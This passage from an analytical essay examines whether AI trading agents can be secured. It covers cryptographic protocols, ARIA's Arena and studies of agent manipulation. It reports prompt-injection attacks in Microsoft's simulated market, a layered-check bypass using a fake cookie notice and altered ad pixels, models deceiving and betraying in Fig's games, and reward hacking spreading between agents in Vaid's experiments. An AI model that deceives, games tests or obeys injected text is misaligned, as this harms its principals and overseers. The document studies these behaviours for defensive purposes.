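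The value of a guarantee depends on what it assumes about the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes that the model may be working for the attacker. The agent can act only by submitting code, and a compiler rejects any code that would use a right the agent lacks or send private data where it may not go. The model can't persuade the compiler to make an exception. This is very close to the protection that *Gaming the future* aims for, at least for harms that someone can describe in advance as a misuse of rights.

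### Trading and comparing secrets with a stranger

Access control protects an agent's own resources. To trade, the agent also needs some assurance about what happens between it and the other party, and cryptography offers several ways to provide this.

The simplest example is the escrow account from the bicycle sale, run by a smart contract. This is a program on a blockchain, a network of computers that all carry out the same steps and check each other's results, so neither trader can change the program or stop it. If a delivery company's signed receipt arrives within seven days, the contract pays the seller; otherwise it returns the buyer's money. Both agents can read these terms in advance and rely on the contract to carry them out, as long as the network works as intended and the code has no mistakes. The receipt is the weak point because it confirms that a box was delivered, not that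 the bicycle was inside. A party can also use the reliability of smart contracts to make a threat believable.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their private information without revealing that information to each other. Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary, perfectly honest referee who privately receives each party's input and reveals only the result. A protocol is secure if the parties learn no more from it than they would from the referee.

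Before haggling, for example, the two agents may want to know whether a deal is possible at all. The buyer's maximum is $80 and the seller's minimum is $50, but neither wants to reveal its figure. To keep the example small, suppose both use multiples of $10 up to $100. The seller's agent writes down the right answer for every maximum the buyer might have:

| Buyer's maximum | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $70 | $80 | $90 | $100 |
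|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a deal possible? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The buyer's agent now sends ten digital padlocks, one for each column, and keeps the key to the eighth. The mathematics behind the padlocks prevents the buyer's agent from having a second key, and the seller's agent cannot tell which padlock the first key opens. The seller's agent locks each answer with the matching padlock and sends back all ten. The buyer's agent opens the eighth, finds "yes" and reports this to the seller's agent.

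Cryptographers call this step oblivious transfer, and they can build much larger calculations out of many such steps. The seller's agent never learns which answer the buyer's agent opened, and the buyer's agent never sees the other nine. Each still learns whatever follows from the "yes" itself, so the buyer's agent knows that the seller would take $80, and the seller's agent knows that the buyer would pay $50. The agents should run the protocol only once, because in four runs with different made-up maximums, the buyer's agent could work out the seller's minimum exactly.

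A dishonest seller's agent could send a nonsensical list, such as alternating yeses and noes. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more, prevents this. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is always right, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. The seller's agent can use a similar but more mathematical method to prove that its list is a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, without revealing where it switches. A buyer's agent could likewise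 prove that its bank has signed a balance of at least $65, without showing the balance.

Trusted hardware can do much of this with less mathematics. The owner of a computer can normally read and change anything that runs on it, but a trusted execution environment is a sealed area of the processor that keeps even the owner out. The two agents could send their figures to a ten-line program in such an area, which would release only "yes" or "no". Before sending anything, each would check the chip's attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that the sealed mode of one line of Nvidia chips slows work down by no more than 7 percent, which makes it practical to run a whole language model inside. The paper also lists ways researchers have extracted secrets, such as by timing the processor's memory or watching which parts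 of it a program uses. Everyone involved must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Agents that can prove they have forgotten

Sealed hardware also lets an agent promise to forget what it has read, a promise no person can keep. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to see information before paying for it, but once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay. Suppose someone is selling a list of underpriced bicycles for $200. In the scheme that Schlegel and Sun propose, the buyer puts $200 in escrow and her agent reads the list inside a sealed area. If the agent wants the list, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer gets her money back, and the hardware erases both the list and the agent's memory of it, so only the agent's refusal leaves the sealed area.

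Forgetting can even weaken a threat. Schlegel and Sun imagine a mafia that extorts money from a different business every day. The mafia gains by killing an owner who offers too little, because later owners hear of it and offer more. If all the owners verifiably forget the past together while the mafia watches, a reputation for killing becomes worthless, and the mafia does best to accept low offers. If only one owner forgets, it doesn't help, because killing that owner would still lead the others to offer more.

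However, not everyone benefits when an agent can forget. In another of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Knowing this, a customer who would pay 0.5 waits for the second day. The shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that provably forgets its customers charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. But the customer's average gain drops from 0.325 to 0.25, so the customer loses more than the shop gains, even though the forgetting works as promised.

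### ARIA's programme to build these tools

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is spending nearly £50 million on tools like these for AI agents. ARIA's plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes the tools as infrastructure for contracts, and counts any security protocol between two parties as a contract. An agent would turn its principal's loosely stated wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with the other agent, choose or design a protocol to enforce it, and report back with evidence of what happened.

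ARIA gives four examples of what this might allow. A small clinic's agent could set up a privacy-preserving exchange of health data in seconds, which today takes lawyers and specialists. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for the pollution it brings into their street. A lender could prove that it has deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision. Two people's agents could deal directly with each other, without a platform that sets the rules and sees everything. ARIA says that cryptography is still too slow for many of these uses, while secure hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. It suggests using hardware where little is at stake or as one defence among several.

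The programme concentrates on coordination and leaves alignment to others. Its tools will compete against each other in an open competition called the Arena, where each agent receives a task and a security policy, such as not to leak certain data. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) proposes separate scores for utility and security because an agent that never interacts with anyone is perfectly secure but useless. Most current agents are useful but insecure. Some teams will enter as attackers, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season.

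ARIA planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* web page now gives early 2027. The page describes a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. An initial specification is out. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools and two more working on theory, including models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. The Arena has not yet produced results, but its two scores are a good way to judge the whole proposal, which needs agents that are safe and still able to trade.

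### Where the guarantees end

A protocol calculates what the parties have agreed to calculate, using the numbers they enter. Suppose the agents go further than the yes-or-no test and use a protocol that sets the price halfway between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum. Honest figures of $80 and $50 give a price of $65. If the buyer's agent enters $60 instead, the price drops to $55 and the buyer gains $10. If the seller's agent also exaggerates and enters $70, the protocol finds no possible deal, and both lose a sale that would have benefited them. The protocol runs securely in each case, as it also would if an agent entered $400 because it mistakenly believed an ordinary bicycle was worth that much.

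A protocol also doesn't guarantee that the agreed calculation is a good idea. Two rival shops could use secure computation to fix a common price without showing each other their costs, and the cryptography wouldn't help their customers.

Timing causes a different problem, because in the padlock protocol the buyer's agent learns the answer first and could then fall silent or lie about it. Better design can't solve this in general. In 1986, the computer scientist Richard Cleve studied two parties who try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At some point, one of them knows more about the result than the other and can tilt it by quitting then. Cleve proved that in a protocol with r rounds, a cheat can always tilt the result by an amount at least proportional to 1/r, so adding rounds can shrink the advantage but never remove it.

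When most participants are honest, they can finish the calculation even if one quits. With only two agents, one cheater leaves no honest majority. Cleve's limit doesn't apply to a few calculations, such as comparing two numbers from a short list, but these need a more elaborate protocol than the padlocks. The usual remedy is for each agent to put down a deposit, say $20, and forfeit it to the other if it quits early. This works as long as an agent would gain less than $20 by quitting.

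Most of these protocols also depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, which can turn out to be wrong. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic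 published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no direct harm, and the purpose of the review is to find such flaws early. The attack also remained impractical against the larger keys. Designers should still worry about how ordinary it was. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog post, points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only known tools applied more thoroughly than before. According to the post, this kind of work will probably threaten signatures and other public-key methods more than the ciphers that scramble messages between parties who already share a key. Those ciphers are deliberately messy and hard to untangle, while public-key methods depend on a handful of structured problems that too few people have studied for anyone to be certain they are hard. Dealings between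 strangers depend heavily on public-key methods. AGENTCAP's tokens, a chip's attestation and a bank's statement of a balance all rely on signatures.

An attacker often doesn't need to break the mathematics. Anthropic had earlier found that the same model could exploit mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programmers use to implement the algorithms. The mathematics was sound, but the code implemented it incorrectly. An attacker can also use an agent to mislead the person it works for. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP with GPT-4o only aimed to make the agent write something. A gateway that checks payments has nothing to check when an agent tells its principal that a dishonest seller is reliable, and the principal then approves the payment herself.

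### Several weak walls

Defenders of the proposal rely on several safeguards at once, and some recent designs support this approach. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) combines two barriers. One checks every outside action, much as AGENTCAP does. The other keeps secrets from the model by replacing them with reference numbers, so an agent can plan a payment with card "ID 7" without seeing the card number. Attacks succeeded in 0.64 percent of cases on AgentDojo and never on another benchmark, while the agents could still do useful work. On a test of leaks, 3.23 percent got through.

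Limits on an agent's authority reduce the damage even when every other protection fails. If an agent's token allows a single payment of up to $70, a successful attacker can take at most $70. Deposits, short expiry times and human approval for large sums limit losses in the same way. Engineers can also replace a broken signature scheme if they designed the system to allow it.

Layered safeguards protect less when the same attack defeats them all. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all fail on the same attacks, one in ten does. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks against branch steering, then designed an attack that got past each. The first check compared what the model reported with the web page's underlying code, so a fake cookie notice written into that code passed. The second check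 used another model to confirm what the first model had seen. To get past it, they altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible account of what it was clicking, and the second model accepted that account. Checks that draw on the same evidence tend to fail together, so a second safeguard is most useful when it relies on something the attacker cannot write to, such as the principal's own spending limit or the marketplace's record of past prices.

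## Whether AI agents can tell a good deal from a manipulated one

Permissions, escrow and spending limits restrict what an agent can do with its principal's money. Designs such as CaMeL also stop hidden text from rewriting the agent's plan. But the agent still has to decide which offers to accept, and the proposal's second premise depends on that decision, because the freedom to refuse bad deals doesn't help an agent that can't recognise them.

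### Coordination without alignment

ARIA says agents need three things before they can deal with each other on people's behalf. An agent needs alignment, so that it faithfully represents what its principal wants, and enough intelligence for the task. It also needs coordination, the ability to negotiate and check agreements with parties whose aims compete with its own. ARIA works on coordination and believes this work can progress separately from the other two, even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

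The escrow account from the bicycle sale supports ARIA's view, since it protects the buyer's money regardless of the two agents' goals or how clever they are. But it can't protect the buyer from her own agent. If a shop pays the agent's developer a secret commission, the agent may buy there for $75 even though another shop sells the same bicycle for $60. The escrow account would work correctly and still release the $75 on delivery.

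Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use game theory to study agents that act for others. In a delegation game, the agents make all the moves, but every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. Their example is a pair of self-driving cars. Each car can take the motorway or a beachfront road, and both suffer delays if they choose the same route:

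| First car | Second car | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Each car scores more on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. Both cars chose correctly given their own payoffs, but the first car's payoffs leave out its passenger's liking for the scenic beachfront road. If its payoffs had matched her preferences, the first car would have taken that road, and the passengers would have got 4 and 6.

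Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's faithfulness and its skill separately. For faithfulness, which they call individual alignment, they put the agent's payoffs and the principal's on a common scale and calculate how far apart they are. The result is 1 if agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are exactly opposed. For skill, or individual capability, they take the other agents' choices as given and ask how well the agent does by its own standards:

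skill = (payoff achieved − worst possible payoff) / (best possible payoff − worst possible payoff)

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $80, and her agent can buy the bicycle for $60, buy it for $75 or not buy it at all. Her gain is then $20, $5 or $0. A faithful agent that picks the $75 shop by mistake has a skill of 5/20, or 0.25. An agent that picks the same shop to earn a commission has a skill of 1, since it fully achieved its own goal. The buyer pays $75 either way, but a more capable model would help her only in the first case. In the second, it would only get better at finding commissions.

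In general, principals do well only if their agents are faithful, skilled and able to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly faithful and skilled agents can face a game whose only equilibrium leaves their principals with almost none of what they stood to gain. In the bicycle sale without escrow, a milder case, two such agents would both withhold and lose the sale. ARIA is therefore right to treat coordination as a separate problem, but the theory also implies that coordination tools can't make up for unfaithful or incompetent agents.

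So ARIA can do the research separately, but it can't keep the results separate. Its open questions include how to stop an agent that interprets its principal's wishes from pursuing the wrong goal.

### Deals that people get wrong

A critic of the book's chapter on AI argues that people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them, so a trade that someone freely accepts may not be an improvement by any common-sense standard. The danger grows with the difference in ability. An AI system much cleverer than its customers could sell them something addictive, or lead them through a series of attractive trades that left them poorer, without crossing any boundary. To prevent this, the critic argues, someone would have to work out which trades are good for people. That means making common sense systematic and correcting it where it is inconsistent or mistaken, which is a key part of the alignment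 problem that the proposal was meant to avoid.

*Gaming the future* judges a party's benefit by what that party chooses, so its test counts a mistaken purchase as a gain. A harmless example comes from Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace in which Claude models traded on behalf of employees. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well from an interview of less than ten minutes, but it evidently didn't know he owned that snowboard.

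How much this objection matters depends on the deal. A buyer can list most of what she wants from a second-hand bicycle, such as a top price of $70, the right frame size and working brakes. An agent can follow that list with little understanding of her life, and a right to return the bicycle can correct an occasional mistake. She can't write such a list for a ten-year contract, or for a deal with an AI system that offers things nobody has bought before. The objection is therefore weak against simple shopping agents but much stronger against the book's larger hope of voluntary trade between people and AI systems far more capable than they are. The book expects AI assistants to help people negotiate such deals, but they can do so only if they are faithful and skilled themselves.

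### Lies in a simulated market

Even a simple purchase may require an agent to detect lies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft-developed simulated market in which AI models act for both customers and businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Her agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

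The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price paid. They valued a suitable meal at twice its average price and an unsuitable one at zero. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and the dish costs $11 on average. If her agent pays $11 for it, she gains $11 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and loses $11 if it doesn't.

Some businesses then lied in their descriptions, inventing awards and customer reviews or warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection, such as a fake system instruction to choose that restaurant every time or a fake emergency alert claiming that the FBI was investigating the restaurant's competitors.

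Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the fake emergency alert had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and the small models also fell for invented awards and reviews. Both small models came out after GPT-4.1, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. A principal who uses a small model to save money may therefore be giving up some security.

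Leading models seem to be getting harder to manipulate. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, attacks on agents without added protection succeeded less often with GPT-5.4 than with the older GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 still failed about one time in three. That is far too often for an agent that can spend money, especially as an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70 percent of the time. An attacker who tailored the text to a particular model would probably succeed more often.

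The researchers supplied the lies in Magentic Marketplace, but *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) offers some evidence that agents will also deceive on their own initiative. Fig is a system that creates or modifies text-based games to give AI models an opportunity for a chosen kind of behaviour. Its researchers told five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to play to win. The models attempted sustained deception in 55 percent of episodes and betrayal of an earlier understanding in 50 percent. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary trading, because Fig's games are designed to make such behaviour tempting. The models also attempted "exploitation" in 30 percent of episodes, but Fig uses the word to mean using a loophole in the rules, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents take advantage of each other.

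### Taking the first offer

An agent also has to compare honest offers, and the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace barely did. Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some of the tests, so an agent that resists manipulation evidently may still fail to compare offers.

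Accepting the first offer does no harm if the later offers are no better. But suppose three sellers in turn offer the same bicycle for $75, $70 and $60. An agent with a limit of $80 that accepts the first offer gains the buyer $5 instead of $20. Nobody has deceived the agent, and the buyer is still better off than if she had bought nothing. Competition normally protects buyers from high prices, but it can't protect one whose agent won't wait for competing offers. Sellers also have less reason to cut their prices if replying faster wins more customers.

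Having more businesses to choose from made the results worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to use minimal reasoning, so it might have lost less with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

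The agents did much better when the market gave them the three businesses that best matched each request, so they didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came very close to the best possible total for customers. This suggests that agents can choose a good deal when they are given a short list of well-matched businesses.

Even without better models, a marketplace might be able to fix the first-offer problem by holding all the offers for a minute and releasing them together. In a separate test, the researchers listed three identical businesses in varying order, and GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. These models seem able to consider several offers at once but to have trouble waiting for them. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may already be better at waiting.

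### When one side has the better agent

An agent that ignores lies and compares offers can still lose to a better negotiator. Anthropic tested this during Project Deal without telling the participants. In the real market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus.

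The real market worked well, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could estimate how the model affected the price of the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, given that the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

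The participants hardly noticed a difference between deals made by Opus agents and deals made by Haiku agents. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive did not pay significantly less.

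The right to refuse gives little protection here. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30, a sale at $38 benefits her, so her agent has no reason to turn it down. She could set a minimum of $50, but then she might not sell the bicycle at all. The weaker agent can therefore follow the proposal's rule and still give most of the gain to the other side. A principal who doesn't notice the difference has no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

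Anthropic ran Project Deal in December 2025 and has since released stronger models. Progress alone won't necessarily close the gap, because the price depends partly on the agents' relative skill, and the stronger agent may keep its advantage if both improve equally. The gap would close if cheap models became so good at bargaining that extra skill no longer affected the price. Project Deal can't show whether that has happened. Its traders were also colleagues with little reason to be ruthless, and companies dealing with strangers may press an advantage much harder.

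### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from the agents they work with, without any attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

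In most experiments, the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. How often it cheated depended heavily on what it could see of other agents' work:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
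| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94 percent is far too large to be explained by differences in experimental design. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. They can also learn a working method from the cheat, which would explain why some copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it.

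In teams where nobody had yet submitted anything, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, without an example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

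This is a problem for any plan to secure agents one at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when tested alone, and a tester might have approved it for use on that basis. But it cheated almost every time it saw a teammate get away with cheating. Nobody had altered its software, stolen its keys or planted an instruction, so an access control system would have had nothing to block. A test of a single agent is therefore reliable only for similar conditions. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests.

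Vaid tested only programming, but trading agents also learn from shared records, such as reviews and lists of past sales. An agent that sees sellers profit from false descriptions might start writing them too. It would then endanger others even if it were perfectly protected from attack.

Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how models compare may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The cheating also did not always last, as none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

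Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did so after two warnings. But when the system had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Replacing an agent between tasks also removed most of the bad influence. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though they could no longer see anyone else's work. The rate was 32 percent among agents that had never seen a cheat, and 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Replacement also discarded any useful experience the notes left out.

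## Whether an agent can be unexploitable and still cooperate

With escrow, two agents can trade safely even if each would cheat the other given the chance, but many dealings have no escrow. Suppose two banks' agents can swap lists of fraudulent accounts every week. Each sends its list or sends nothing, without knowing what the other has done until afterwards. Preparing a list takes work, but receiving one is worth more than that work, so the agents are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The proposal's second premise is that a secured agent can refuse whatever doesn't benefit it and still cooperate. Without enforcement, that depends on whether any strategy can both protect an agent and let it cooperate with others.

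### Why perfect safety rules out cooperation

Roman and colleagues show that the two aims conflict. Their prisoner's dilemma, again, pays each agent 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner 0. If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner defects, it expects:

(1 − p) × 1/4 + p × 0 = 1/4 − p/4

The agent falls p/4 short of its security level of 1/4 unless p is 0. An agent that insists on its full security level can therefore never cooperate first, so two such agents will defect against each other forever.

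An epsilon-safe strategy may fall short by up to a small amount, epsilon. In a single round of this game, that allows an agent to cooperate with probability up to four times epsilon. If epsilon is 0.01, the agent can cooperate up to 4 percent of the time, which achieves almost nothing in one round but can achieve a great deal over many rounds.

### Staking a little and reinvesting the gains

Roman and colleagues use the term "risk capital" for the amount an agent is willing to lose. They adapted the idea from games such as two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim in those games as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing the payoff that perfect play would secure. A player can do this by risking only what it has already won in expectation. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can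 use the same accounting to build trust.

Suppose both agents follow this method and cooperate with the same probability p. Adding up the four possible outcomes, each expects:

(3/4)p² + 1 × (1 − p)p + 0 × p(1 − p) + (1/4)(1 − p)² = 1/4 + p/2

So each agent risks p/4 and expects to gain p/2, twice as much. If it adds the gain to its stake, the stake triples on average every round:

| Round | Stake | Probability of cooperating | Expected gain |
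|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.50 |

By the fourth round, both agents cooperate every time. Starting with a stake 100 times smaller would delay this by only five rounds.

A partner that always defects takes the 0.01 in the first round and gets nothing more, because the agent has no stake left. A partner that cooperates for a while and then turns on the agent can take back what the agent has gained. But it can't push the agent's expected total more than 0.01 below the security level of 1/4 per round, however long the game lasts. This holds only if the agent counts what its choices earned on average against the partner's behaviour and ignores lucky coin tosses.

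The table slightly overstates how quickly the agents reach full cooperation, because it assumes they raise p in step. In the proof by Roman and colleagues, the partner starts by defecting and responds to the agent's cooperation one round later, so the agent spends its stake before it gets anything back. With these payoffs, if the partner copies the agent's previous probability, the stake triples every two rounds, and the agent first cooperates for certain in round 7 instead of round 4. The conclusion still holds, because the payoff lost to caution falls almost entirely in the opening rounds and does not keep growing as the game gets longer.

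Roman and colleagues' algorithm, ARCTIC, gives a weight of epsilon to the belief that the partner rewards cooperation, and the remaining weight to the belief that the partner will do whatever hurts it most. It plays the best response to this mixture, then raises or lowers epsilon by the amount its expected payoff was above or below the security level. They trained small neural networks on this principle and had them play 100 rounds. Each side earns 25 points if both always defect and 75 if both always cooperate.

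| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Learner trained only to encourage cooperation | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| ARCTIC with no initial stake | 34.1 | 24.8 |
| ARCTIC with an initial stake of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 |

The protection worked very well, with ARCTIC losing less than half a point to the adversary even with an initial stake of 1, enough to cover four betrayals. But cooperation grew much more slowly than in the worked example, and ARCTIC agents with that stake captured only about 40 percent of the possible gain. This is partly because the training treated an agent as cooperative if it cooperated at least half the time, and two agents that cooperate exactly half the time would score only 50.

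The opening stake mattered even more in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by betraying a cooperator but a lone cooperator gets nothing. Ordinary learners scored 99.5 out of 100 with each other and 0.1 against an adversary. ARCTIC agents with no stake scored 27.0 with each other, barely more than if they had never cooperated. With a stake of 1, they scored 73.4 with each other and still scored 24.6 against the adversary.

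An agent using ARCTIC must know its security level and what counts as cooperating. Both are obvious in a game with two moves but hard to determine in an open-ended business relationship. Roman and colleagues also point out that the security level is a low standard. A partner could leave an ARCTIC agent with slightly more than 1/4 per round and keep most of the gain while still meeting that standard.

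### Tit-for-tat and the cost of a mistake

Tit-for-tat, a much older strategy, needs no probabilities. It cooperates in the first round, then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the 1980s with two computer tournaments, in which every program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, the first against a small field and the second in a field of 63.

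Tit-for-tat is also epsilon-safe over a whole match. After a betrayal it defects until the partner cooperates, and that cooperation gives tit-for-tat 5 points before the partner can betray it again. Its expected total therefore never falls more than 1 point below its security level of 1 per round, however long the match lasts. Tit-for-tat risks that full point at the start, whereas ARCTIC can risk a small fraction of it.

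Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving 1980s programs and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent, so with different luck it might have become the famous one. The field also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it, and on average the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time.

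Its main weakness is that it can't recover from a mistake. Suppose both banks' agents play tit-for-tat, and in week 2 one of them fails to send its list because of a software fault:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Second agent | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

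The agents keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake might restore cooperation or lead to constant defection. Over a long enough run, the agents spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 percent of moves at random, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which can end a cycle of retaliation, finished tenth. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is slightly unfair because the entrants would probably have planned for errors if the rules had included them. But AI agents will face errors, since payments fail and messages arrive late. In a larger tournament with 272 strategies, the best performers were programs tuned by machine learning. They cooperated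 with each other and exploited weaker players.

### Extortion that leaves its victim better off

Tit-for-tat gives both players nearly equal scores over a long match. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force a partner to accept an unequal split, which game theorists had assumed for decades was impossible. A player who remembers only the previous round can fix the relation between the two players' long-run average scores, no matter what the other player does.

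One of their examples uses Axelrod's payoffs. Alice cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Alice's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Alice cooperated and Bob defected | 1/2 |
| Alice defected and Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These numbers guarantee that, in the long run:

Alice's average − 1 = 3 × (Bob's average − 1)

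Alice's gain over mutual defection is three times Bob's. If Bob always defects, both get 1. He does best by always cooperating, in which case Alice cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so he averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and she averages 3.73. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a player that kept adjusting its strategy to raise its own score always ended up cooperating fully and giving the extortioner her maximum score.
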